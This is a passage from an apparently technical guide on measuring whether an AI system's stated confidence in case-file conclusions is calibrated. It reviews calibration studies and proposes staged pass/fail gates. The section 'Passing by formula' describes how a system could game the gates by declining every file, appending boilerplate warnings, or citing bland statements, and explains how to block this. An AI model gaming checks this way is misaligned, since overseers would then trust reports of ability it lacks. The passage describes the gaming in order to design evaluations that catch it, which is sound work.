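The form of the evidence needs to stay constant too. Zhang and colleagues gave models the same clues either turn by turn or in one summary. Accuracy differed by less than one point on average, but in the twenty-questions game the sufficiency probe on Qwen2.5 7B fell from 63% to 13% with the summary. The office should also start a new conversation for each version of a file, because removing a document mid-conversation and asking whether the system is still sure may put pressure on it. In *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, a different group, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), sent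 Llama 3.1 8B persuasive messages after it had answered trivia questions. The calibration error of its stated confidence rose from 0.22 to 0.42, and it gave up correct answers far more often than it corrected wrong ones.

Removing evidence may have no effect because the system already learned the answer in training. Running the system on the question alone shows whether it did. Because of this possibility, *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026), which removes the relevant articles from a search index of 21 million passages, counts correct answers separately from wrong answers and abstentions.

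The same information may also remain elsewhere in the file, for example when the other side's letter quotes the missing clause. *Search Engines Never Say No* keeps a question only if none of the 50 best remaining passages contains the answer. *MuninAI* (2026), which describes a research assistant for scientists, tests the assistant on 50 questions with and without their 49 source papers. Before every run, the study checks that the papers are present in one library and absent from the other, and it turns off web access so that the assistant can't fetch them again.

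Removing evidence can also leave traces. If the application still mentions "the attached expert's report", the system may lower its confidence because of that phrase alone. This is useful, but it won't help with a file that never mentions the report. The office can test both cases by first leaving the references in and then deleting them. Someone should also read a few of the altered files, since a contract that jumps from clause 3 to clause 5 is not a realistic example of missing evidence.

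To separate the effect of losing the decisive evidence from the effect of removing any document, the office can make two versions of each of the twenty files from the sign test. One version omits the decisive document, and the other, as a placebo, omits an irrelevant document of similar length. Suppose average confidence is 85% on the complete files, 77% without the decisive document and 82% without the irrelevant one. Then only five of the eight points lost are specific to the decisive document. If the system's success rate fell from 90% to 50% without the decisive document and stayed at 90% without the irrelevant one, confidence should have differed by 40 points between the two versions. The evaluator can also run a stricter sign test that counts the files in which removing the decisive document lowered confidence more than removing the irrelevant one did.

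## What a stated confidence responds to besides the evidence

A system's stated confidence depends at least partly on the evidence if it falls when a clerk removes the decisive document. It can also depend on the wording of the prompt, how plausible an answer sounds, irrelevant text in the file and which round numbers the model tends to write. One recent study argues that it depends most on whether the model would keep its answer.

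### Confidence and the decision to commit

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer a question and then, in a separate step, rate their confidence using one of ten verbal labels or a number from 0 to 100. Neither step mentioned abstaining. Later, the model saw its answer again and chose whether to show it to a fictitious user or replace it with "I don't know". Each question therefore produced a confidence rating, a result (right or wrong) and a decision (commit or abstain).

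Kumaran calculated two AUROCs for the same confidences. One measures how well they separate right answers from wrong ones, and the other how well they separate the answers the model committed to from those it withheld. The difference is the decision–truth gap:

$$\Delta_{DT}=\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{abstention}}-\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}.$$

Four models that answered without written reasoning, including GPT-4o and Gemma 4, each took two multiple-choice tests. For the verbal labels, the gap between predicting commitment and predicting correctness was positive in all eight combinations of model and test, from 0.05 to 0.26. For token probabilities, which Kumaran first calibrated on separate questions, the gap ranged from −0.06 to 0.14 and was close to zero on average. Token probabilities also separated right answers from wrong ones better, with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.53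 to 0.65 for the labels.

Four reasoning models showed the same gap for stated confidence in 15 of 16 combinations, with a median gap of 0.16. Token probabilities are a weaker comparison for these models because the answer is usually fixed before the model writes the final letter, so the probability of that letter reflects little of any earlier uncertainty. In four of the seven combinations where Kumaran had both measures, stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than token probabilities did.

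A positive gap can occur even when confidence measures only correctness. Suppose a perfectly calibrated system withholds every conclusion below 75%. Its confidence predicts the decision without error but can't do the same for correctness, because some conclusions marked 90% are wrong. Kumaran acknowledges this problem and uses a residual analysis to address it.

The analysis fits a straight line that predicts stated confidence from token-probability confidence, and keeps the residual, which is the difference between the stated confidence and the line's prediction. If a model states 95% where the line predicts 80%, the residual is +15 points. Residuals of the verbal labels still predicted abstention in all eight combinations (median AUROC 0.64), but they predicted correctness no better than chance (median AUROC 0.49). Kumaran also removed from token-probability confidence the part that stated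 confidence could explain. That residual predicted both correctness (0.69) and abstention (0.63).

Kumaran concludes that stated confidence has a component tied to commitment and isn't just a noisy estimate of correctness, but the residual analysis can't distinguish a separate commitment signal from a bad estimate that the model acts on. The argument is that if confidence were only a noisy estimate, the residual would be pure noise and would predict neither the decision nor correctness. This holds only if the noise affects the report and not the decision. Suppose a system has an 80% chance of being right on half its files and 60% on the other half, and misjudges each chance by 15 points, upwards or downwards at random. It states 95% or 65% on the first half and 75% or 45% on the second, and withholds anything below 70%. Its confidence is only an inaccurate estimate of its chance of being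 right, yet it predicts the decision perfectly and correctness poorly (AUROC 0.56). After subtracting the true chances, the remaining errors predict every decision but don't predict correctness.

In either case, some of the variation in stated confidence affects what the system does next but is unrelated to whether its conclusion is right. So if the system also decides which files to send to a person, the office's reviewer can't treat its decision to keep a file as independent support for the 95% it wrote on that file.

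### Steering the model's activations

Kumaran also applied a simple classifier to Gemma 4's internal activations from just after the model had answered, before the prompt mentioned abstaining. The classifier predicted whether the model would later abstain with an AUROC of 0.94, but predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of only 0.66.

To test for a causal effect, Kumaran took the model's average activations on the 100 questions with the highest stated confidence and subtracted the average on the 100 with the lowest, which gives a direction in activation space. Kumaran removed the part this direction shared with a similar one for token probabilities, then added the rest to the model's activations while it was deciding whether to answer. Steering towards low confidence made the model abstain more often. Steering towards high confidence had a smaller effect, possibly because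 Gemma 4 withheld only about 15% of its answers without steering. Steering with the direction specific to token probabilities also changed how often the model abstained.

The experiment used one model and 200 test questions. It supports the claim that activity related to stated confidence can influence the decision. It doesn't show that the written number influences the decision, and Kumaran doesn't claim that it does.

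### The same answer scored in different prompts

Kumaran's comparison relies on token probabilities, which also depend on the prompt. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, changed only the text before each model's answer when they measured the token probabilities. They kept fixed the answer, the model's stated confidence and the judgment of whether the answer was correct. They tested five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on four question sets, for a total of 20 settings.

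In the "bare" version, the prompt contained only the question and the word "Answer:". The other version used the full prompt that had originally produced the answer, including the instruction to give a best guess and the probability that it was correct. The same answers had an average token score of 15% with the bare prompt and 73% with the full prompt.

| Confidence | Mean ECE | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
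| Stated | 0.433 | 0.702 |
| Token probabilities, bare question | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token probabilities, original prompt | 0.308 | 0.757 |

On average, stated confidence ranked answers better than token probabilities read after the bare question, but worse than token probabilities read in the original prompt. The choice of prompt also changed the ECE in individual settings, but these changes went in opposite directions and canceled out in the mean. Token probabilities were mostly too low after the bare question and too high in the original prompt, so which prompt gave better-calibrated probabilities depended on how accurate the model was. In eight of the 20 settings, the choice of prompt reversed which kind of confidence had the lower ECE, and eight settings showed a clear reversal in AUROC.

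Changing the ECE formula had a much smaller effect than changing the prompt. It moved the difference between stated and token-probability confidence by 0.005 to 0.027 on average, compared with 0.287 for the prompt. The bins made a large difference in the earlier examples where overconfidence in one range cancelled underconfidence in another, but they matter less for models that are overconfident almost everywhere.

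An evaluator also has to decide how to turn token probabilities into a score. Kim and Kang found that using the probability of an answer's first token instead of an average over all its tokens changed the difference in ECE by 0.05 to 0.06. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) examines another issue, which arises with multiple-choice questions, in five small models. If a model is most likely to begin its reply with "The", the letter A may have a probability of only 5% and still be far more likely than B, C or D. Dividing each letter's probability by the total for all the valid letters corrects for this. The correction changed the ECE by 0.149 on average, and in one case from 0.891 to 0.066.

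These results don't overturn Kumaran's. Kumaran read the token probabilities at the point where the model chose its answer, and mostly used multiple-choice questions. When Kim and Kang switched to multiple choice, changing the prompt never changed which kind of confidence had the higher AUROC. But an engineer who reads that token probabilities are better or worse than stated confidence needs to know the exact prompt before applying the result to free-text conclusions.

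### Plausible wrong answers

Kim and Kang also gave the models ready-made answers and had them state only the probability. On average, the models gave the correct reference answer 5.6 points more confidence than a wrong answer that another model had given to the same question. They gave the correct answer less confidence in 22% of pairs and the same confidence in 46%. Answers taken from unrelated questions averaged 18%, so the models did reject absurd answers, but they had much more trouble with wrong answers that sounded plausible.

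Wording affected stated confidence more than correctness did. On one set of trivia questions with several accepted spellings, models gave the standard form of a correct answer 11 points more confidence than another accepted form. When a model had got a question wrong, it gave its own wrong answer about as much confidence as the correct one. This is a reason for the office not to check a colleague's draft conclusion by asking the system how confident it is in the draft, unless the office first tests that use separately. The models were small and had to answer briefly, so larger ones that reason first may do better.

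In *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025) suggest that a model with little information about a subject may assign a claim higher confidence simply because the claim appears in the prompt. In their example, a model that can't identify Kang Ji-hwan might assign 60% to the claim that he was born in 1980 and also 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990. When they tested a small Qwen model, its total confidence across competing answers was higher, on average, for questions it got wrong than for questions it got right.

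### Hard questions and irrelevant text

Karmakar and Chatterjee tested their five main models, which have 3 to 8 billion parameters, on MMLU-Pro, a difficult exam with up to ten options per question. The models answered 16% to 29% of the questions correctly, but each model's mean stated confidence was 60 to 78 points higher than its accuracy, or roughly 85% to 98%. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.61 to 0.78 for stated confidence and 0.09 to 0.50 for token probabilities.

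On four easier tests, neither kind of confidence was consistently better calibrated. So an office that tested one of these models only on routine files would learn little about what the model's stated confidence means on difficult files.

Irrelevant text in the prompt can also raise a model's stated confidence. *Reasoning Shift* asked models to rate identical pieces of reasoning. Qwen3-32B gave its highest confidence score to 62% of maths problems when the prompt contained only the problem, 68% when 128 tokens of Shakespeare came first, and 90% when 16,000 tokens did.

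The extra text also made the model stop checking sooner. When the researchers deleted the last 64 tokens of its reasoning and let it continue, it finished within the next 64 tokens in 46% of cases with the long text in front and 21% without it. Other models in the study solved fewer olympiad problems when irrelevant text came first, with gpt-oss-120b's accuracy falling from 74% to 64%. A case file padded with correspondence could therefore produce higher confidence and worse conclusions, though nobody has shown this for case files. A Shakespeare play is also easier to recognise as irrelevant than an old letter from the other side.

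### Few distinct values

Merdjanovska and colleagues had Qwen3-32B classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative and state a confidence from 0 to 100. The model used only eight different values, and more than half of its confidences were exactly 95%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also mostly used a few values.

This limits which cases an office can send to a reviewer. If it rejected the least confident 23.6% of Qwen's classifications, 97.9% of the rest were right. To reach 98%, it had to move the threshold to the next stated confidence value, which meant rejecting 39.7%.

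Ties can also distort comparisons between methods. Researchers often plot accuracy against the share of cases rejected and calculate the area under the curve. In the office's table, rejecting every conclusion below 95% leaves 40 files, of which 85% are right. By convention the curve ends at 100% accuracy when all files are rejected, and many researchers join the points with straight lines. Halfway along the last line, with 20 files accepted, the curve would show 92.5% accuracy. But the system marked all 40 files 95%, so the office could only pick 20 at random and should still expect 85% of those to be right. Merdjanovska and colleagues recommend a curve that stays level until the next real threshold. With that change, counting agreement across four runs dropped from first to last among the five methods they compared.

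They also propose a way to get finer values from a single reply. Instead of taking the digits at face value, an engineer averages over the digits the model could have written:

$$\sum_{d=0}^{9}10d\,P(\text{first digit}=d)+\sum_{d=0}^{9}d\,P(\text{second digit}=d).$$

If the model writes "95" but gave the first digit a 60% probability of being 9 and a 40% probability of being 8, and was certain of the 5, the weighted average is 91%. This method produced at least 630 distinct values on each of four datasets. The office would need to reject 28.1% of the film-review classifications, instead of 39.7%, for 98% of the rest to be right. The average ECE barely changed, from 0.235 to 0.234, so the finer values help an office choose a threshold but don't make the percentages more accurate. The method also needs access to token probabilities.

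### What stated confidence is still good for

Stated confidence does contain information about correctness. In each of Kumaran's eight combinations, the models withheld wrong answers more often than right ones, by 3 to 22 percentage points. Kumaran and colleagues had earlier found that models use confidence when deciding whether to abstain, and that stated confidence helped predict those decisions even after the researchers accounted for token probabilities.

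Abstaining benefited the user only modestly. GPT-4o was right on 63.7% of questions when it had to answer all of them. When it could abstain, it withheld 56.6% of its answers and was right on 69.1% of the rest. Similarly, when the researchers steered Gemma 3 from low to high confidence, the share of questions it answered rose from 33.5% to 93%, while its accuracy on them fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%. If steering didn't alter the answers, those the model withheld at low confidence but gave at high confidence were right about 51% of the time, not much less often than those it gave at low confidence.

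An evaluator can also correct for a model's tendency to accept whatever it is asked about. Wang and Stengel-Eskin ask for confidence in each competing answer separately, then divide each figure by the total if the total exceeds 100%. Suppose the office's system states 85% for "the claim is valid" and, in a new conversation, 45% for "the claim is invalid". The corrected confidence in "valid" is 85/130, or 65%. With open questions, the model must first produce the alternatives, and a second program gives less weight to those that overlap. Their full method averages the corrected confidence with the agreement between repeated answers.

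They tested it on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions written to be hard for leading models. The figures are for two commercial models from 2025.

| Confidence | GPT-4.1: ECE | GPT-4.1: AUROC | Gemini 2.5 Flash: ECE | Gemini 2.5 Flash: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True-or-false question | 0.547 | 0.644 | 0.409 | 0.617 |
| Stated for several guesses at once | 0.338 | 0.632 | 0.535 | 0.566 |
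| Agreement between runs | 0.220 | 0.750 | 0.170 | 0.748 |
| Full method, written text only | 0.161 | 0.605 | 0.079 | 0.697 |
| Full method, with token probabilities | 0.089 | 0.786 | 0.088 | 0.762 |

The version that uses only written text has a lower ECE than agreement between runs, but ranks answers worse. An office that wants accurate percentages could therefore reasonably choose a different method from one that wants to know which files to check first. All the methods except the true-or-false question could use up to ten model calls per question, or the equivalent in alternatives, so they cost more than asking for a single stated figure.

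### Training a model to state its chance of being right

Developers can also change the model itself. In 2022, Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 to state calibrated confidences. Li and colleagues used training to make token-probability confidence follow the evidence more closely. A natural next step is to reward calibration during reinforcement learning, which trains a model by scoring its answers.

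If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the stated confidence has no effect on it, so the model has no reason to state an accurate figure. Suppose the developer subtracts the Brier penalty. For an answer with a chance $p$ of being right and a stated confidence $c$, the expected reward becomes

$$p-\bigl[(c-p)^2+p(1-p)\bigr]=p^2-(c-p)^2.$$

The expected reward is highest when $c$ equals $p$, and is then $p^2$. Because $p^2$ grows with $p$, the model still does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. If the log score were subtracted instead, a model could get a higher expected reward by giving an answer it was sure was wrong. An answer with a 20% chance of being right, given with 20% confidence, would have an expected reward of −0.30, while a deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence would get zero.

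This calculation shows what such a reward favours, not how well a trained model would do on new kinds of files. The estimator that Li and colleagues trained on exam cases stated confidences that were too low for emergency patients. Kumaran suggests that current training methods may reward a cautious or confident style without tying it to correctness, but the abstention experiments don't test that explanation.

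### How old the figures for leading models are

Calibration figures for named models go out of date quickly. The SimpleQA results above describe GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 2025, and OpenAI and Google have since released newer models. The results also come from only one test, which is difficult.

Kumaran's study from June 2026 tested newer reasoning models, including a preview of Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2 Thinking. Its main measures concern ranking, so they don't show whether answers marked 85% were right 85% of the time. Across all eight models and both prompts, the AUROC of stated confidence for correctness ranged from 0.51 to 0.77. Dai and colleagues' results for GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 are more recent, but those models gave the probability of an event described in a memo, not their confidence in their own conclusions. None of these figures can replace a measurement on the office's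 files.

### What an evaluation has to hold fixed

The office should keep the whole prompt, including any instructions about tone or caution, unchanged while it collects settled cases. When Karmakar and Chatterjee asked for a percentage instead of a decimal between 0 and 1, and phrased the request as a question, every model remained overconfident on MMLU-Pro. In four of the five, overconfidence changed by less than ten points. Such a change matters little for models whose stated confidence is 60 points too high, but a change of nine points could eliminate or double the office's average gap.

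Small changes can also affect whether the system gives a usable number. With one rewording of the task, Mistral-7B produced a readable confidence for only 0.2% of the film-review sentences. The scale matters for the same reason as the wording, so the office shouldn't pool verbal labels, decimals and percentages.

The model also needs to give its answer and confidence in the same order each time, because a figure stated before the conclusion refers to the file as a whole, while one stated afterwards can refer to that conclusion. Kim and Kang always had the model answer first, so their results don't show how much reversing the order would change the numbers.

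The office also has to record the exact model version, because a supplier can update the model behind the same product name. Wang and Stengel-Eskin, for example, name the version of GPT-4.1 dated 14 April 2025. If the supplier withdraws a version, the office can run the old and new versions on the same files before the change.

Comparing the confidences stated by an old and a new version of the system requires no settled cases, and neither does comparing two prompts or testing the removal of a document. If the change in confidence has a standard deviation of 12 points across files, as in the earlier example, the average change over a hundred unsettled files has a standard error of 1.2 points. A large change means that the old calibration results, and any correction based on them, no longer apply. A small change is weaker evidence that they still apply, because the new version may state the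 same confidences but be right less often.

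## Running pass/fail checks before measuring calibration

The office should look for faults that need repair before it uses months of settled files to measure calibration, because a change to the prompt or the model can make earlier calibration results obsolete. It can find many of these faults within weeks by using discrete gates, the pass/fail checks that a system must clear before the next stage of evaluation.

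### Four gates for the case-file system

The confidence gate requires every reply to contain one conclusion and one number from 0 to 100, in the agreed place. A program can check this. An unreadable reply counts as a failure and goes to a reviewer, so that the office doesn't overlook the files that were hardest for the system. Ortiz used a similar rule in his video experiment, counting a reply as an abstention if the program couldn't parse it or if it lacked an answer or a confidence.

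The citation gate requires every document the system cites to be in the file and to support the claim attached to it. A program can confirm that the document exists, but a person has to read the passage to judge whether it supports the claim.

For the missing-document gate, the office keeps a list of the documents each type of case requires, and the system must name any that are absent. Under the stricter decisive-document gate, if the one document that would settle the question is absent, the system must decline to conclude or ask for it. To test this, a clerk marks the decisive document in a complete file, removes it and runs the system on the rest.

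The system should write a provisional conclusion and a confidence for every file, including those where it declines to answer. The office logs both, but when the system declines, the reader sees only its request for the decisive document. Without these logs, the office couldn't measure how the system's confidence changes when that document is missing. Ortiz's reply format makes the logging easy because it has separate fields for the answer, the confidence and a flag for abstaining.

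None of these gates requires a settled file, so the office can run hundreds of checks in the time its reviewers take to settle forty cases. The four gates are a reasoned choice for this office and not a published standard.

### One failure, and many files without one

A citation to a document that isn't in the file is evidence of a fault by itself, unlike a single wrong conclusion marked 85%. An engineer can start looking for the cause the same day. A calibration study might never reveal the fault, because it counts the file as a success if the conclusion is right.

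One failure in 60 files is weak evidence of how common the fault is, because it is compatible with a failure rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 8%. Some failures are also disputable, since two careful readers may disagree about whether a paragraph supports a claim, and the clerk may have marked the wrong document as decisive. A second person should check every apparent failure and a sample of the passes, so that the corrections don't all favour the system.

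If the system passes every check, the office can calculate an upper limit on its failure rate. With a true failure rate $\pi$, the chance of $n$ passes in a row is $(1-\pi)^n$. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, set this chance equal to the error they will accept and solve for the rate. At 95% confidence the upper limit is

$$\pi_u=1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

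| Files without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Approximation 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 5% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |

Specialists in drug safety call the approximation in the last column the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30.

Carter and Woolson warn against concluding that a treatment is harmless because a small study found no harm. They also use the formula in reverse to plan a study. Up to 31% of patients who receive a certain cancer drug are expected to lose some hearing permanently. If seven patients also receive a protective treatment and none loses hearing, researchers can say with 90% confidence that the rate of hearing loss with the treatment is below 31%.

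The office can plan its pass/fail checks in the same way, starting from the failure rate it can tolerate. Readers will easily notice a missing confidence level, and it does little damage, so a limit of 5% may be enough. An unsupported citation can go unnoticed, which is a reason to set the limit at 1% and check 300 files. At ten minutes per file, checking them takes one person 50 hours.

Ortiz's experiment shows that a short run without failures proves little. He tested his pipeline on 50 questions, allowing one retry for replies the program couldn't parse, and had no failures. In the main run, 3 of 300 replies failed. The two results are consistent, since a system with a 1% failure rate has a 61% chance of getting through 50 questions without a failure.

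The limit also depends on how thorough the checker is. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a study with no adverse events to ask how thorough the search for them was. If the office's checker overlooks half of all unsupported citations, the upper limit on the true rate is about 10% after a clean run of 60 files and 2% after a clean run of 300. The limit is also higher for small groups within the sample. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes applying the rule of three to subgroups such as age groups. If only 12 of the 60 files are construction disputes, the limit for those disputes is 22%.

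A rule that allows no failures will reject many good systems. A system with a 1% failure rate passes a 60-file check 55% of the time, and a 300-file check only 5% of the time. The office can instead decide in advance to allow one failure in 93 files, which supports the same 5% limit on the failure rate as no failures in about 60. The same system would then pass 76% of the time.

### Repairs and restarted counts

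Suppose the office measures the average gap on 110 settled files, and then discovers that the system doesn't name missing documents. An engineer adds an instruction to the prompt to fix this, which may also change the stated confidences. The office's nearly three months of data then come from a version of the system it no longer uses. If the office had run the pass/fail checks first, it would have found the fault before collecting those data.

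The loss can be smaller than this suggests, because the reviewers' rulings are still current even though the old confidences are out of date. If the office has kept the files as they were, it can run the repaired system on all 110 and compare the new conclusions with the old rulings. This works well for a question with two answers, such as whether a claim is valid. It works less well for free-text conclusions, which a reviewer may have to judge again, and it is misleading if the engineer used the same files to develop the repair. Reviewers who saw the old system's conclusion may also have leaned towards it. The argument for running gates first is therefore strongest where rulings are hard to reuse, though the gates take so little effort that there is little reason to run them later.

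The office needs to know exactly which system each result describes. Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022), in *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*, define a version as a unique reference to the system and the state of its components at one point in time. For the office, those components include the model, the prompt, the list of required documents and the software that reads the files. When any of them changes, the following rules apply:

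- The new version takes every gate again on fresh files. A repair to one gate can break another.
- The file that revealed the fault joins a permanent test set. The new version must pass it, but it doesn't count towards the 60 or 300, because the engineer designed the repair to pass it.
- The calibration count returns to zero. The office records results from rerun files separately from results on new ones.
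- If the office only corrects the printed percentage after the system has written it, the gate results stand. The corrected percentage still needs settled files that played no part in fitting the correction.

Repeated attempts also raise the chance that an unreliable system passes. A system that fails on 5% of files has a 4.6% chance of passing a 60-file check. If an engineer makes four repairs that don't help, and the system takes the check again after each one, its chance of passing at least once in five attempts is 21%. An office that expects repairs can use 72 files for the first attempt, 86 for the second and 99 for the third, halving the permitted chance of a wrong pass each time. The total chance of wrongly passing a system that fails on 5% of files then stays below 5%, however many attempts it makes.

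The clinical AI experts consulted by Vasey and colleagues disagreed about changing a system during its evaluation. In a comparative trial, such changes can make the results impossible to interpret. In early, small studies, developers can improve the system over several rounds, if they do so safely and report the changes, and then use a fixed version in the larger trial. The office can treat the pass/fail checks like the early studies and the calibration measurement like the larger trial.

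### A plan in five stages

The following plan is a reasoned design, based on the sample sizes in this and earlier sections. It isn't established practice.

| Stage | Condition for starting | Cases | What the office may claim after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gates | A fixed, recorded version | 60 unsettled files per gate, 300 for citations | The fault occurs on at most about 5% of such files (1% for citations) |
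| Direction of change | All gates passed | 40 unsettled files, each in three versions | Confidence usually falls more without the decisive document than without an irrelevant one |
| Average gap | Confidence moves in the right direction | About 110 settled files | Mean confidence is within ten points of the share right |
| Coarse calibration | Average gap within ten points | About 460 settled files, including the earlier 110 | Conclusions marked 95% are right more than 90% of the time |
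| Calibration by evidence state | Coarse calibration passed | About 160 settled files for each evidence state | Mean confidence is within ten points of the share right in each state tested |

The direction stage uses the sign test. The system states its confidence on each of 40 files three times, once with the complete file, once without its decisive document and once without an irrelevant one. It passes if removing the decisive document lowers its confidence more than removing the irrelevant one in at least 26 files. Ties count against it. This stage comes before any calibration measurement because it uses no settled files and fails a system that always states 70%, which would pass the average-gap stage.

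For the average gap, "no significant overconfidence" would be a poor condition for passing, because even a badly overconfident system can meet it on a handful of files. Instead, the 90% confidence interval for the gap should lie entirely within a margin $m$ on either side of zero. If the system is truly calibrated, it has an 80% chance of meeting this condition with about

$$n\approx 8.6\,\frac{\overline{p(1-p)}}{m^2}$$

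files, where the bar is an average over files. With the office's mix of confidences, this gives about 110 files for a margin of ten points and 50 for a margin of 15. The system in the office's table of 100 files, with a gap of nine points and a standard error of 4.3, would fail at either margin.

Coarse calibration uses two confidence levels, 95% and everything below it. To claim that conclusions marked 95% are right more than 90% of the time, the office needs about 185 of them, assuming the true rate is 95%. Since 40% of files get that confidence, it needs about 460 settled files, which takes almost a year. By then, the office can also estimate how often conclusions below 95% are right, to within about five points.

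*Learn then Test* (2021) applies a similar idea to image classification. Its method uses exact binomial probabilities to test the error rate among the answers a classifier does not withhold. In the experiment, the researchers limited that error rate to 15% and excluded any confidence threshold that left fewer than 25 answers. In the office's table, six of the 40 conclusions marked 95% were wrong, an error rate of 15%. But the exact binomial upper bound at 90% confidence is about 25%, so the office could not claim to have met a 15% limit.

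The last stage repeats the average-gap test for separate evidence states, such as files without an expert's report. If the system is right on three quarters of these files, the test needs about 160. At four such files a month, collecting them would take more than three years. The office can get an earlier answer by removing the report from complete files that are already settled and comparing the system's answers with the existing rulings. That result applies to files with a report removed, which may differ from files that arrive without one.

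The pooled threshold that Vangala and Navya tested failed badly on tweets in Oromo and Tigrinya, languages for which their classifier had no training data. The system labelled 9% of the Oromo tweets and 17% of the Tigrinya tweets without human review, and only 34% and 38% of those labels were correct, close to chance for three categories. With separate thresholds, it sent at least 95% of the tweets in each language to a person. The office should likewise send every file in an untested evidence state to a reviewer.

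The order of the last two stages is debatable. An office that receives many incomplete files could reasonably test the evidence states first, since 160 files from each of two common states take less time to collect than 460 files.

### Fixed orders of testing in medicine

Clinical trials face a related problem when they measure many outcomes, because each extra test is another chance of a false positive. The *Statistical analysis plan for the EuroHYP-1 trial* of therapeutic cooling fixes the order of the tests in advance. The statisticians test each outcome at the full 5% level until a result isn't significant, then calculate the remaining p-values only for exploration.

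The fixed order limits the total risk of a false claim. Suppose the claims for the first two stages are true and the claim for the third is false. The office can make a false claim only if the system passes the third stage, which has at most a 5% chance of happening. If the system fails, the office makes no later claims. Without this rule, five independent tests could have a 23% chance of at least one false claim. *Testing for a treatment effect in a selected subgroup* proves the 5% limit for a treatment whose benefit never falls as a biomarker rises. Researchers start with the patients who have the highest levels and work downwards until a test fails. The four gates also need no correction for multiple tests, because the system has to pass all of them.

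*The Contribution of Bayesian Methods in Solving the Paradoxes* criticises fixed orders as wasteful and arbitrary. One non-significant result prevents researchers from drawing conclusions about any later outcome, even though they have already collected the data and a different order might have allowed those conclusions. The office can reduce this waste as the EuroHYP-1 statisticians do, by analysing the later stages anyway and calling the results exploratory. For example, if the system fails on the average gap, separate figures for complete and incomplete files may help an engineer find the cause.

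The comparison with trials holds only for a single version of the system. A trial's outcomes all concern the same treatment, but when a system fails a pass/fail check, developers repair it, and any exploratory results then describe the old version.

In a closer parallel from clinical AI, Vasey and colleagues compare early, small-scale evaluation of a medical AI system to phases 1 and 2 of drug trials, which focus on safety and performance before phase 3 tests efficacy on many patients. They note that small clinical studies usually have too few cases for firm conclusions about efficacy. Sixty files at a gate are likewise too few for a claim about calibration. Their guideline, DECIDE-AI, draws on 151 experts from 18 countries, but it covers what researchers should report, not how to run a study. They also write that the field has no agreed names or definitions for the stages. Their comparison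 supports evaluating in stages, but not the particular order or case counts in the office's plan.

### Calibration after the gates have removed some files

Gates can undermine a calibration result by changing which conclusions the reader sees. The system that always states 70% is calibrated when half the files are complete and half are incomplete. Once the decisive-document gate holds back the incomplete files, the remaining conclusions are right 90% of the time, so the system is underconfident by 20 points. A system with the same success rates that always states 90% is overconfident by 20 points over all files but perfectly calibrated on the complete ones.

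Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay (2022), in *Calibrated Selective Classification*, define the property the office needs. Let $G$ be 1 if the system's conclusion reaches the reader and 0 if it doesn't. The system is selectively calibrated if

$$P(Y=1\mid C=c,\ G=1)=c$$

for every confidence $c$ among the conclusions that get through. They give an artificial example in which the stated probabilities are correct for one kind of input and too low by a fixed amount for another. Rejecting the second kind removes the whole error.

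They also prove that, for any model and any minimum share of accepted inputs, some way of rejecting inputs leaves the calibration error no higher than before. But in their experiments on photographs and lung scans, some standard methods of rejecting unusual inputs made calibration worse than rejecting nothing. Their method, which trains a small network to reject inputs on which the model's confidence is likely to be wrong, reduced the error. *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) extends this method by giving the network a score for how far an input lies from the training data, because confidence may be less reliable for distant inputs. Fisch and colleagues used 6,282 scans for the lung task, so an office with forty settled files a month could hardly train such a network.

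The office can instead measure calibration on the conclusions that pass the gates. This choice can change the result substantially. Ortiz's model had an expected calibration error of 0.067 over all its answers, but 0.018 over the 191 answers above a confidence threshold of 0.71. Nearly all of those 191 had a confidence of at least 90%, and even a calibrated system would have an error of about 0.017 by chance with 191 answers in one bin.

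Measuring calibration after the pass/fail checks also leaves fewer files to measure. If the checks hold back half the files and the missing documents never arrive, collecting the 110 settled files needed to measure the average gap takes five and a half months instead of less than three.

The office should record which cases the gates hold back. When Fisch and colleagues limited the lung model to its most confident predictions, the patients who still received one were mostly those with a low predicted risk of cancer. A disproportionate number of the patients who did develop cancer received no prediction. The office's gates could similarly delay claimants who struggle to get documents, and a calibration figure for the remaining files wouldn't show this.

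### Passing by formula

A system can pass a gate without the ability the gate is meant to test. If it declines every file, it passes the decisive-document gate. If it ends every reply with "the expert's report may be missing", it passes the missing-document gate whenever the clerk has removed the expert's report.

The office can prevent this by including files that call for the opposite response, where the system must not report a missing document because the file is complete, or must not decline because the decisive document is present. The clerk should also choose at random which document to remove, if any. If each test file lacks one of the four documents or none, a system that always gives the same reply is right on only about one file in five and has practically no chance of passing 60. To keep the 5% limit for each kind of mistake, the office needs about 60 files for each, because files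 that test for false alarms don't test for missed documents.

The citation check is harder to protect from gaming. A system could cite the application for a bland statement that it obviously supports, and leave the claim that decides the case uncited. The checker should therefore identify the claims the conclusion depends on before looking at the citations, and count any without a citation as a failure.

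Even an honest pass doesn't show that the percentage means anything. Only the later stages test the number.

### Using the system in the meantime

The plan takes about a year to reach the end of coarse calibration. An office that already uses the system won't switch it off for that long, so its reviewers would see untested percentages, which the evaluation was meant to prevent.

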